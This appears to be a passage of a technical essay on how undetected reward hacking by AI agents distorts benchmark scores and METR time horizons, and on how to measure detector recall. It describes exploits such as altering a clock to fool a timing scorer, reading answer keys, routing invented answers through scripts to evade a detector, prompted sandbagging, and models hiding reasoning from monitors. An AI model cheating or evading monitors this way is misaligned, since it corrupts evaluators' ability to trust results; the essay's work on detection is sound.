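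These chances assume that misses are independent, but a detector may miss a whole type of cheat. In the extreme case, a detector with 90% recall catches all of a model's cheats nine times in ten and none of them the rest of the time. The chance of a wrong answer is then 10% for both Claude models, which is much lower than the earlier 57% for Claude Opus 4.7 but five times the earlier figure for Claude Opus 4.8. A margin of several passes protects less than it seems to if a single trick can account for all of them.

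Whether a wrong result is dangerous depends on what happens when an agent reaches the threshold. If 12 passes trigger extra safeguards, a missed exploit causes an unnecessary precaution. If 12 passes qualify an agent to work on a company's servers, the company gets an agent that can't do the job. In either case, when a score is near the threshold, evaluators with a small suite can read every pass, such as the 19 from Claude Opus 4.7.

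### Rankings when one system hides its cheating better

The earlier comparison of two models assumed that the detector had the same recall for both. If it does not, the difference between their scores (system 1 minus system 2) carries an error of

c₁(1 − r₁) − c₂(1 − r₂).

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each had 15 clean passes in the Cybench baseline, plus five and four cheated passes respectively. If a detector caught 95% of Opus's cheats but only 70% of GPT-5.5's (invented recall figures), the error in the score gap, Opus minus GPT-5.5, would be 21.7% × 0.05 − 17.4% × 0.30, or −4.1 points. GPT-5.5 would appear to be ahead by about one puzzle, although the two were level and GPT-5.5 had cheated slightly less.

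Some rankings would stay the same however many exploits were missed. Claude Opus 4.7 had 11 clean passes and GPT-5.4 had only 10 passes of any kind, so no failure to catch cheating could put GPT-5.4 ahead. Evaluators can check their own results by assuming that the lower-ranked system's flagged passes were honest and that some of the leader's accepted passes were not. If reclassifying one or two passes changes the order, they should say so beside the ranking.

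In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to evade detection. In a comparison, such a model would both look more honest and keep more of its unearned passes.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR gets a time horizon by fitting a curve to a system's passes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the formula behind METR's original results. If p is the system's chance of passing a task that takes a person time t, then

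log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, α reflects the system's ability, and the log-odds fall by the slope β each time the task length doubles. The chance of success is 50% when the right side equals zero, so the horizon is h = 2^(α/β).

METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The odds of success therefore fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over about 2.4 doublings of task length, or by a little over 40% per doubling. This decline is gradual, so the model fails some short tasks and passes some very long ones.

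METR's original method finds the values of α and β that make each system's results most likely. Nguyen and Fithian found that a variant that gives all systems the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of their 12 measures.

### What one false success adds to the horizon

When METR misses a cheat, it counts a success in this calculation where it would otherwise have counted a failure. The effect is easiest to work out if we assume that the slope is fixed, every task counts equally, the system attempts each task once, and there are d evenly spaced tasks for every doubling of length. We also assume that the shortest tasks are short enough for the system to pass nearly always, and the longest are long enough for it to fail nearly always.

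1. With the slope fixed, the best-fitting curve is the one whose predicted number of successes equals the actual number. (This follows from setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to α to zero.)
2. Moving the curve to the right by Δ doublings adds an area of Δ beneath it, because the curve falls from 1 to 0. With d tasks per doubling, the predicted number of successes rises by dΔ.
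3. If k false successes raise the actual number by k, the curve has to move until dΔ = k.

With d tasks per doubling, k missed exploits therefore multiply the horizon by 2^(k/d). Two misses raise it by 22% if there are seven tasks per doubling, and double it if there are two.

With a fixed slope and equal weights, the result depends only on the total number of successes. The value of the slope and the length of the task on which the system cheated do not affect it.

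The formula underestimates the effect when the suite lacks long enough tasks. If the system has a chance q of passing the longest task, shifting the curve by Δ doublings adds only about dΔ(1 − q) successes, because the suite has no longer tasks to pass. For small changes, the horizon therefore rises by about k/(d(1 − q)) doublings. The last column below gives exact results for a suite whose longest task is as long as the true horizon, using GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's slope.

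| Tasks per doubling | Missed cheats | Horizon multiplied by, with plenty of longer tasks | Horizon multiplied by, with no longer tasks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 12 |

The factor of 12 arises because the system now passes nearly every task, so the curve has to move a long way to predict even one more success. If a system passes every task, no finite horizon fits best.

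Fitting the slope as well makes little difference to the 50% horizon when many tasks lie on both sides of it, and a few false successes still add about k/d doublings. But if the longest task is at the horizon, the effect depends on which task has the false success. A false success on the longest task flattens the curve and, to a first approximation, raises the horizon by nearly 5k/d doublings, compared with 2k/d for a fixed slope. A false success on a very short task can lower the horizon by making the curve steeper.

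A past fitting error at METR shows how the slope of the curves affects the 50% horizons. Until March 2026, METR's calculation included an unintended penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones (METR, 2026).

The assumption that every attempt counts equally also doesn't hold for METR's real data. METR runs each system on a task several times and divides the task's weight among the runs, so a miss in one run out of four counts as a quarter of a task. It also groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a large family less weight. According to Nguyen and Fithian, a task in a family of n has a weight of 1/√n. If one exploit works on all nine tasks in a family and the detector misses it every time, the false successes count as three tasks.

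Misses probably cluster like this, at least within a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one system ran the same task repeatedly, its runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted by the simple model. An exploit that works once may therefore work in most of the system's runs on that task.

Nguyen and Fithian also question the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with task length. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems, so a small gain in ability can carry a system across much of that range. If METR adopted their curve, a few false successes could move a horizon in that range by much more than k/d doublings.

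### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can be used to test the formula. METR ran a monitor based on GPT-5 over 385 runs from HCAST and RE-Bench, its two suites of longer tasks. The monitor flagged 27 runs, and reviewers confirmed that 14 of them were successful cheats. The time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes with those 14 runs counted as failures, and about 3 hours 50 minutes with them counted as successes.

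The runs covered 90 HCAST tasks and a few from RE-Bench, with about four runs per task, so the 14 cheated runs were equivalent to about 3.5 tasks. At seven tasks per doubling, the formula predicts an increase of half a doubling, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 49 minutes.

The formula is too rough to expect a match this close. It ignores the family weights and the fitted slope, and its density of seven tasks per doubling comes from a count of tasks between one and four hours. The errors from these simplifications may have partly cancelled. Still, the result suggests that k/d is about the right size when the horizon is well within the range of the tasks.

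The formula can also be turned into a recall requirement. If a system's cheated passes are worth m tasks and the reader will accept a horizon that is too high by a fraction g, then

r ≥ 1 − d·log₂(1 + g)/m.

With m = 3.5, keeping the inflation to 10% requires a recall of about 73% if there are seven tasks per doubling, and 92% if there are two. METR's monitor caught 95% of known cheats by other models at a similar threshold. If it caught the same share of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheats, the ones it missed raised the horizon by only about 2%.

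Ordinary flaws in the tests mattered more. METR found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous, and removing them raised the horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. Removing them and counting the cheats as successes gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly twice the original estimate. The 95% confidence interval was already wide, from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Before METR rescored the 14 runs as failures, its upper end was about 10 hours.

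None of this changed METR's conclusion that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research or of surviving and spreading outside human control. METR considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for those dangers. At seven false successes per doubling, it would take about 20 false successes to raise the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours, which is 2.9 doublings. Missed cheats would have made the model look more dangerous than it was, so for this decision METR had more reason to worry that it had wrongly counted real ability as cheating. That is why it checked the higher estimate too.

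Errors in the human completion times can also change the result more than a few missed cheats. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too high or too low by the typical difference between one person and another. At seven tasks per doubling, it would take missed cheats on more than eight tasks to move the horizons that far.

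The doubling time of horizons was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Missed cheats don't change the doubling time if they inflate every system's horizon by the same factor, but they distort it if newer systems have more undetected cheats. Suppose horizons really double every four months, and missed cheats add half a doubling to the horizon of this year's best system but nothing to last year's. The data would then show 3.5 doublings in a year instead of three, and a doubling time of 3.4 months.

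### The 14 tasks between one and four hours

The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best systems of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that METR had only 14 tasks in that range. It adds that getting one or two more of them right "significantly increases" the horizon.

The range from one to four hours spans two doublings, so the 14 tasks in it average seven per doubling. One extra success would then raise the horizon by about 10%, and two would raise it by about 22%. That could reorder two closely matched systems, but it is small compared with METR's stated uncertainty. A commenter on the essay cites METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

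The fitted curve also depends on tasks outside the one-to-four-hour range. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's slope, half of the curve's response to new data comes from tasks between about a quarter of the horizon and four times the horizon, and the rest comes from tasks even further away. This makes the estimate steadier but can produce odd results. The essay gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but still got a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. It had failed all six of METR's two-to-four-hour tasks, which lowered the whole curve.

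Another commenter estimated horizons using only tasks of similar length. The intervals became somewhat wider, but the trend was similar. A METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a different one and also found exponential growth. One of the original paper's authors nonetheless agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was among the main reasons people read too much into the time horizon.

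The essay also reconstructs METR's trend from each system's overall accuracy and a fixed slope, without using results on individual tasks. It presents this as a sign that the horizon may add little to plain accuracy. Both the reconstruction and the k/d formula work because, with a fixed slope, only the total number of successes matters. The overall scores given in a further comment allow a rough check on d: 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, which had about twice the horizon. The five-point difference is 8.5 of the 170 tasks then in the suite, so a doubling took eight or nine more successes, not far from the seven in the one-to-four-hour range.

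A more serious problem for the horizon is that the topics of these tasks are public. Many of the tasks are hacking contests and machine-learning problems, which companies have commercial reasons to train on anyway. Such training could raise the pass rate on many of the 14 tasks at once without leaving a forbidden step in any transcript for a detector to find. The essay does not claim that any company has done this to improve its horizon.

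### Whether longer tasks help

By early 2026 the best systems had moved beyond the four-hour range. In January METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It reported much tighter confidence intervals for recent models as a result. The Decoder counted five tasks of 16 hours or more, which implies that the other 26 take between eight and 16 hours.

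The new tasks soon stopped being enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra describes the suite as nearly saturated, with few very long tasks, and notes that METR more often has to guess how long those take a person. The many tasks between eight and 16 hours help estimate the horizon of a system in that range, but an estimate above 16 hours depends on five tasks and the shape of the curve.

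A few missed exploits could change the ranking of such systems. An AI-generated news item credited to Smith puts GPT-5.4 at about 5.7 hours when cheating counts as failure, but it relies on an observer's account of preliminary METR results, so it is weak evidence for the exact number. If the number is right, Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead by a little over one doubling. Missed cheating on seven or eight tasks would close that gap if there were seven tasks per doubling, but about two would be enough if there were only two tasks per doubling.

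GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case, with estimates from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how cheating is treated. By the simple formula, at seven tasks per doubling, it would take 32 tasks' worth of cheated passes to produce this difference of at least 4.6 doublings. Far fewer could be enough as estimates approach the length of the longest tasks, because each extra success then moves the curve further than the last.

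Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

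Adding enough longer tasks should make the horizon less sensitive to missed cheats. In the earlier table, adding many tasks beyond the horizon reduces the effect of two misses from 55% to 22% at seven tasks per doubling. But if the new tasks are sparse, the estimate will still be unstable for a system whose horizon falls among them. At two tasks per doubling, two misses double the horizon even when the suite extends far beyond it.

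The open-ended tasks change the kind of cheating that can succeed. In one, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. An agent can't pass a task like this by deleting a test or reading the answer from the grader's memory. It could still submit someone else's design, and the scorer would have to recognise that it was copied.

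Quan and colleagues found lower recall on long transcripts. If length is the reason, longer tasks may also make cheating harder to detect. If a longer suite halves the effect of each missed cheat but the detector misses twice as many, the error in the horizon stays about the same.

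## What recall detectors have been shown to have

The corrections and minimum rates in the earlier sections all depend on recall, which is much harder to measure than precision. To measure precision, evaluators only have to check the attempts that the detector flagged. Sediqin and colleagues checked 87 of their detector's cheating verdicts by hand and confirmed them all. With 95% confidence, the detector's precision on such runs is therefore above 96%.

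Those 87 checks don't measure recall, which also depends on how many cheating attempts the detector cleared. A detector that flagged agents only when they confessed would have nearly perfect precision but could miss most of the cheating.

Evaluators can estimate recall by creating cheats for the detector to find, reading every transcript, comparing what two detectors find, or reading a random sample of the attempts the detector cleared.

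### Planted and prompted cheats

Evaluators who create the cheats themselves know how many there are, so they can measure a detector's recall. Sediqin and colleagues tested their detector, which checks where an agent's values came from, by inserting the correct answer into runs it had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing accounted for the inserted answer, but only 2 of 45 in which executed code wrote the answer, an evasion they had acknowledged.

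Recall was therefore 4% when agents passed an invented answer through a script and 95% when they didn't. If agents did this with one in ten of their invented answers, overall recall would be 86%, and if they did it with half, it would be 50%. A test with planted cheats can't show how often agents do this in practice.

Evaluators can also plant opportunities to cheat and let the agent decide whether to take them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two shortcuts, a hidden solution and readable tests, to a suite of 89 command-line tasks, and its software records each use of them. The agents choose for themselves whether to cheat, and the labels are reliable. But the software records only the planted shortcuts, so an agent that uses a different one looks honest in the data.

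This limit also applies to larger collections. *hacktrace* (2026) covers 173,561 coding transcripts, but the agents could act only through two files, one for their solution and one for the tests. They could not, for example, mislead a language model grading their work. A detector's recall on that collection therefore does not measure its recall on cheats of that kind.

Another option is to tell agents to cheat. For *Terminal Wrench*, a public dataset, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) added an instruction to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. They collected 3,632 successful cheats on 331 tasks from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In 2,243 of them, the agent submitted a program that passed the tests but contained no meaningful logic. In others, the agent replaced system programs or read the answer key. The cheats vary widely, but an agent told to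 cheat has little reason to hide it, so they may be easier to detect than spontaneous ones.

### Reading every transcript

If people read every transcript and recognise every cheat, they can measure a detector's recall by counting how many of those cheats it caught. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations to make sure cheating has not inflated the results. It also tested its automated monitor on cheats that people had identified, to estimate how many the monitor missed.

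The time reviewers need depends on how common cheating is. If 1% of attempts involve cheating, they have to read about 2,900 transcripts to find 29 cases, which takes 725 hours at 15 minutes each. On the Cybench baseline, where a third of the attempts involved cheating, they would have to read only about 90 transcripts, which would take about 22 hours.

Full review also overstates recall if reviewers and the detector miss the same cheats. Suppose 100 transcripts contain cheating, which is obvious in 80 and subtle in 20, and reviewers find only the obvious cases. The detector catches 76 of the obvious cases and five of the subtle ones. Its measured recall is 76 out of 80, or 95%, but its true recall is 81%.

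A version that takes less work is to review only what at least one of several detectors has flagged. *EvilGenie* did this on 154 programming problems with three coding agents. It reviewed 27 cases, spot-checked some of the unflagged solutions, and assumed that the rest were honest. By these labels, GPT-5 missed two of the 12 cheats among 308 solutions by two of the agents, and wrongly flagged three honest solutions.

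This method can reveal a miss only if another detector caught the cheating. If 1% of the nearly 300 solutions that nobody reviewed contained cheating, there would be about three more misses, and GPT-5's recall would fall from 83% to 67%. The researchers thought it unlikely that many illegitimate solutions could pass all the tests, including hidden ones, and also escape the judge. That assumption is plausible for contest problems, where the judge reads a single short program, but it would be much riskier for an agent that had worked for hours on a large project.

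EvilGenie also shows how much a recall figure can depend on a few disputed labels. Both of GPT-5's misses were on a problem with an incorrect test case, where reasonable people could disagree about what counts as cheating. GPT-5 had no known misses on problems without such flaws.

### Comparing two detectors

Two detectors that search the same transcripts can provide an estimate without anyone reading the rest. Suppose detector A finds 60 confirmed cheats and detector B finds 50, with 40 in common. B caught 40 of A's 60, so its recall appears to be two thirds. If B's 50 finds are two thirds of all the cheats, there are 75. In general,

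estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / finds in common.

The two detectors found 70 different cheats between them, and the formula puts the number that neither found at five. A found 60 of the estimated 75 cheats, so its estimated recall is 80%.

The calculation assumes that a cheat A misses is no harder for B to find than any other. This assumption often fails for detectors that read the same transcripts. Suppose there were really 100 cheats, 25 of which left no recognisable evidence in the transcript. If A caught 80% of the other 75 and B independently caught two thirds of them, they would again find 60 and 50, with 40 in common. The formula would still give a total of 75, but A's true recall would be 60%, and the two detectors would have missed 30 cheats instead of five.

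Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) provide a real case in which the total number of cheats is known. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, they trained two small detectors on *Terminal Wrench* transcripts, one with the agents' written reasoning and one without. On a test set with 167 cheats, one detector found 143 and the other found 74, including 67 that both found. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of 158, which is nine too few. That estimate would put the better detector's recall at 91% instead of 86%, and the number of cheats that both missed at eight instead of 17.

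That error is fairly small, but all the cheats came from a labelled collection, so someone or something had already recognised them. The formula could be much less accurate for cheats that neither detector was built to find. If the cheats one detector misses tend to be harder for the other too, an overlap estimate is best read as an upper limit on recall. Evaluators can make the estimate more reliable by choosing detectors that use different evidence, such as a transcript reader and a check for altered files.

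### Sampling the passes that the detector cleared

An evaluator who only wants an accurate average score can do without recall. Let m be the share of unflagged passes that involve cheating. With P for the raw pass rate and k for the flagged passes' share of all attempts, as before, the missed cheats add

error = m(P − k)

to the score. This is the same error as c(1 − r), but evaluators can estimate m directly by reading unflagged passes chosen at random.

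If m, the share of unflagged passes that involve cheating, were 1%, a random sample of 299 unflagged passes would have about a 5% chance of containing no cheats, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. So if reviewers check about 300 randomly chosen unflagged passes and find no cheating, they can be 95% confident that m is at most about 1%.

For example, an evaluation of 10,000 attempts might leave 3,000 unflagged passes. If reviewers read 300 of them and find no cheating, the missed cheats add at most about 0.3 percentage points to the score. Reading them takes 75 hours at 15 minutes per transcript. If the reviewers find six cheats instead, the best estimate is that 2% of the unflagged passes are cheats, with an upper limit of 3.9%. The missed cheats then probably add 0.6 points to the score, and at most 1.2. The evaluators can subtract the 0.6 points.

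Evaluators learn much less about recall from the same sample when cheating is rare. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, a detector flagged 90 cheats and missed ten among 9,415 unflagged attempts. If reviewers checked 300 of the unflagged attempts and found no cheats, there could still be as many as 94 cheats among the 9,415. The evaluators could then say only that recall was at least 49%, although it was 90%.

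Random review also depends on how well reviewers recognise cheats. If they recognise only 80% of the cheats they read, 300 clean reviews put the limit on m at 1.25% instead of 1%, a small difference. But if a type of cheat leaves no evidence in the transcript, reading more transcripts will not reveal it.

### METR's MALT collection

In October 2025, METR published MALT, a collection of 10,919 labelled transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. The table shows the main groups, which add up to slightly more than the total because some transcripts have several labels.

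| Group | Transcripts |
|---|---:|
| Natural cheating | 103 |
| Natural cases of giving up with ample resources left | 32 |
| Other natural behaviour of interest | 49 |
| Prompted sandbagging and similar behaviour | 1,505 |
| Honest, after manual review | 1,014 |
| Presumed honest, without thorough review | 8,229 |

METR found the natural cheats by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and running model classifiers. It confirmed each one by hand. These searches favour cheats that are easy to find, so a monitor tested on those cheats will probably seem better than it would on the ones the searches missed.

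METR estimates that 6% of the runs presumed honest are mislabelled, which suggests many such misses. Six percent of 8,229 is about 490 transcripts, more than twice the number of natural examples in the labelled groups. Many of these may be mild or ambiguous, and the estimate is rough. But if it is about right, the searches found only around a quarter of the natural behaviour METR was looking for.

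The sandbagging examples have a different weakness, which is that they were prompted. METR looked for natural sandbagging but found no severe cases, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks, give up or refuse in various ways without being caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model remove the mentions, changing "According to my instructions, I should make an error" to something like "I want to make an error". METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging could be much subtler.

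METR's monitors are language models that read each transcript in chunks, with the first five messages repeated at the start of every chunk, and give a suspicion score from 0 to 10. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging. METR did not put much effort into improving the monitors' prompts, so better prompts might raise both figures.

Some of the missed cases were obvious. In one run, the agent was supposed to speed up a program, but it altered the software clock so that the scorer would measure time as passing a thousand times more slowly. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the monitor, gave this transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had used valid optimisations without manipulating any timers.

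METR considers a strong result on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks. It advises against relying on transcript monitoring at all to detect sandbagging, because an agent could imitate a weaker model.

### How much a test of a given size can prove

A detector with recall r catches n independent cheats in a row with probability rⁿ. If it catches all n, evaluators can be 95% confident that its recall is at least r when rⁿ is 5% or less. Showing a recall of at least 90% this way takes 29 cheats, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. If the detector misses a few, the number of cheats needed rises considerably.

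| Recall to be shown with 95% confidence | Known cheats needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The number of known cheats needed to test a detector is roughly three divided by the miss rate that evaluators want to rule out. Showing 99% recall therefore takes ten times as many known cheats as showing 90%. Catching all 103 natural cheats in MALT would show only that recall is at least about 97%, slightly below the 97.5% needed for GPT-5.4 on Cybench in the earlier calculation.

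The next table applies the same reasoning to published results. METR's count of 90 assumes that it tested the monitor on all 103 natural cheats.

| Test | Cheats caught | Measured recall | Lowest recall consistent with the result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 judge on EvilGenie | 10 of 12 | 83% | 56% |
| Sediqin and colleagues, answers without a source | 36 of 38 | 95% | 84% |
| METR's best monitor on MALT | about 90 of 103 | 87% | about 80% |
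| Belenky and colleagues' better detector | 143 of 167 | 86% | 80% |

("Lowest" here means the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval. The usual two-sided interval for 36 out of 38 starts slightly lower, at 82%.)

EvilGenie compares its results with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which METR's monitor also missed 16.7% of the cheats. The match is weak evidence that model judges miss about one cheat in six, because both rates are based on few cheats. EvilGenie's rate is two misses out of 12. METR found only 18 cheats in 789 runs, so its rate is equivalent to three misses. Both results are consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 60% to above 90%.

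These calculations also assume that the test cases are independent, but misses tend to cluster. Thirty runs of one task with the same exploit provide little more evidence than a single run. The 3,632 cheats in *Terminal Wrench* come from 331 tasks and one family of prompts, so the effective sample is much smaller than 3,632. Evaluators who report recall should give the number of distinct tasks and exploits as well as the number of transcripts.

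### Why recall varies between tests

Measured recall varies widely across tests, even when the false-positive rate is near 5% in each. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compared four model judges on 1,577 coding attempts.

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% |
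| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% |

Kimi missed about 13% of the cheats and Qwen about 33%, so switching from Kimi to Qwen could by itself make the error in an average score two and a half times as large. The true miss rates may be slightly higher, because the researchers chose the judges' instructions and thresholds using the same attempts on which they measured these rates.

Recall also depends on the type of cheating. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) examined 34 transcripts for each judge to see why some detections failed. Judges often cleared a cheat when a user in the transcript had accepted the solution without noticing the problem. They also relied too much on whether the agent seemed aware of having cheated. When they succeeded, they usually quoted the specific code that faked the result. A judge that trusts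 what others in the transcript say may detect clumsy cheats well but often miss those that come with a convincing explanation.

New exploits are a particular problem because test collections describe old ones. Once evaluators recognise a loophole, they add it to the detector's instructions and usually close it. The detector may then have excellent recall on that loophole, but agents can no longer use it. The cheats that still affect scores are disproportionately ones nobody has described yet, so recall on them may be much lower than the published figure.

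Quan and colleagues' results suggest that recall on short transcripts may not apply to long ones either. EvilGenie notes that in an earlier study, model judges did substantially worse on large software projects than on contest problems. METR has the monitor read in chunks, which gives it less to read at once, but this could miss a cheat whose parts look innocent separately, such as a file that the agent saves early on and uses to replace the grader much later.

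Some evidence of exploits never appears in the transcript. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model that was given the task description, the agent's transcript and the outcome, but no records from the computer that ran the evaluation. The model flagged 35% of the exploits and 62.5% of the legitimate runs, so its verdicts were worse than guessing.

The test was small, and other model judges have done far better on transcripts alone. But it suggests that judges could catch some of the missed cheating if they had the other evidence behind BenchShield's labels. Those labels also drew on the grader's source code, which shows what actions could have changed the score, and on records of whether an action did change it. Evaluators control these sources, so an agent cannot remove the evidence by leaving something out of its reasoning.

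### When the reasoning is hidden

Belenky and colleagues report that a judge's recall at a 5% false-positive rate fell from 0.82 to 0.44 when the judge could no longer see the agent's reasoning. The figures come from *Terminal Wrench*. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score three versions of the cheating transcripts and compared the scores with those of 2,352 honest transcripts.

| Version of the transcript | What the judge could read | Recall at 5% false positives |
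|---|---|---:|
| Original | Actions, reasoning and references to the instruction to cheat | 82% |
| Sanitised | Actions and reasoning, with explicit mentions of hacking rewritten | 62% |
| Stripped | Actions and their results only | 44% |

The full 38-point drop overstates how much removing the reasoning hurt the judge, because the original cheating transcripts also contained the instruction to cheat and the honest ones did not. Belenky and colleagues found that a simple program could separate the two groups about as well as the judge using only the words in the agent's first two actions.

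Comparing the sanitised and stripped versions avoids most of this problem and gives a drop of 18 points. But the rewriting may have removed remarks that a spontaneously cheating agent would have made, so 18 points could understate the loss. The true effect is probably between this and the larger drop. Even the smaller drop would increase the share of missed cheats by about half, from 38% to 56%.

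Belenky and colleagues' own detector relied on reasoning even more heavily, catching 83% of the cheats with the reasoning and 9% without it. They then trained a new version on transcripts with the reasoning removed, and it caught 23%. The actions contained some useful evidence, such as commands that searched for the program checking the answers. The cheats the new version missed consisted mostly of ordinary commands for listing and reading files, which honest agents use all the time.

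METR, by contrast, found that hiding the reasoning made little difference to its monitors' recall on cheating, though it reduced their recall on sandbagging. METR suggests that cheating usually shows up in the code an agent writes, while sandbagging may be visible only in its reasoning. This is plausible, but MALT has only a few cheating transcripts with visible reasoning, so METR could easily have missed a moderate effect. The kinds of cheating also differ. An altered clock is visible in the code whether or not the agent mentions it, but a program that happens to pass weak tests may look like an honest mistake without the agent's explanation.

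Evaluators often have little reasoning to read. AISI found that models frequently did not mention their cheating in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the specific action that AISI classed as cheating. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done.

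Recall measured on a collection of known cheats with full reasoning is too high to use for an evaluation without the reasoning. Evaluators can check the difference by running their detector on the known cheats twice, with and without the reasoning, and then use the result that matches their evaluation.

The problem may grow as models improve. Drawing on AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

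A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes several of the tests. Recent models could solve harder mathematics problems than earlier models without writing down their working. They were also better at leaving particular information out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over very long texts. When AISI told models to break out of weakly protected simulated environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

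These tests measured what models can do when instructed, not how often they hide things in ordinary use. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But the tests are a reason to distrust recall figures from older models. MALT's prompted sandbagging all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a monitor that caught 78% of it may catch less from a model that can plan the same behaviour without writing the plan down.

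## Why one deliberate deception differs from many small cheats

Suppose evaluators run two audits with the same detector, which has 90% recall. In the first, an agent makes 1,000 attempts and passes 50 of them by cheating. The detector misses about five of those, so the score is about half a percentage point too high. In the second, the conclusion depends on a single task, such as breaking into a protected server, and the agent deliberately misleads the evaluators on that task. The detector has a 10% chance of missing the deception, in which case the evaluators reach a false conclusion.

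The evaluators can correct the score for missed cheats. If misses are independent, there will be between one and nine of them 97% of the time, so subtracting the half point they are expected to add usually leaves an error of at most 0.4 points. Evaluators can't adjust a yes-or-no answer by a tenth to account for the chance that they missed a single deception.

The case for treating deception separately has five premises:

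1. Each incidental cheat changes an average over N attempts by at most 1/N.
2. The detector misses these cheats at a stable rate.
3. Evaluators can estimate that rate and subtract the missed cheats from the score.
4. A deliberate deception targets the conclusion, so one success may be enough.
5. A deceiver picks the occasions when detection is least likely.

Reading 300 randomly chosen unflagged passes is enough to check that few unflagged passes are cheats. But if only one of 1,000 transcripts contains the deception that matters, a random sample of 300 has only a 30% chance of including it.

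### What a clean audit is worth

Evaluators usually don't know whether there is a deception to find. They start with some suspicion, and if they run the audit and find nothing, they have to decide how much that should reassure them.

Let π be the probability, before the audit, that the system has deceived them. Here r is the chance that the whole audit catches a deception if there is one, and f is the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest system. Bayes' rule then gives

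probability of deception after a clean audit = π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

For example, take 1,000 systems, 100 of which are deceptive (π = 10%), and an audit with r = 0.9 and f = 0.05. Ten deceptive systems and 855 honest ones pass, so a system that passes has a 10 in 865 chance of being deceptive, or 1.2%. If r is only 0.5, 50 deceptive systems pass and the chance is 5.5%.

To bring the remaining probability down to t, the audit needs

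r ≥ 1 − (1 − f) · t/(1 − t) · (1 − π)/π.

Lowering the probability from a prior of 10% to 0.1% requires a recall of about 99.1%. The table gives the recall needed for other priors, with f = 0.05 throughout.

| Probability of deception before the audit | To reach 5% | To reach 1% | To reach 0.1% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | none | 5% | 90.6% |
| 10% | 55% | 91.4% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

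The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Running 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000 gives a more precise average, but it does not make the detector more likely to catch one decisive act.

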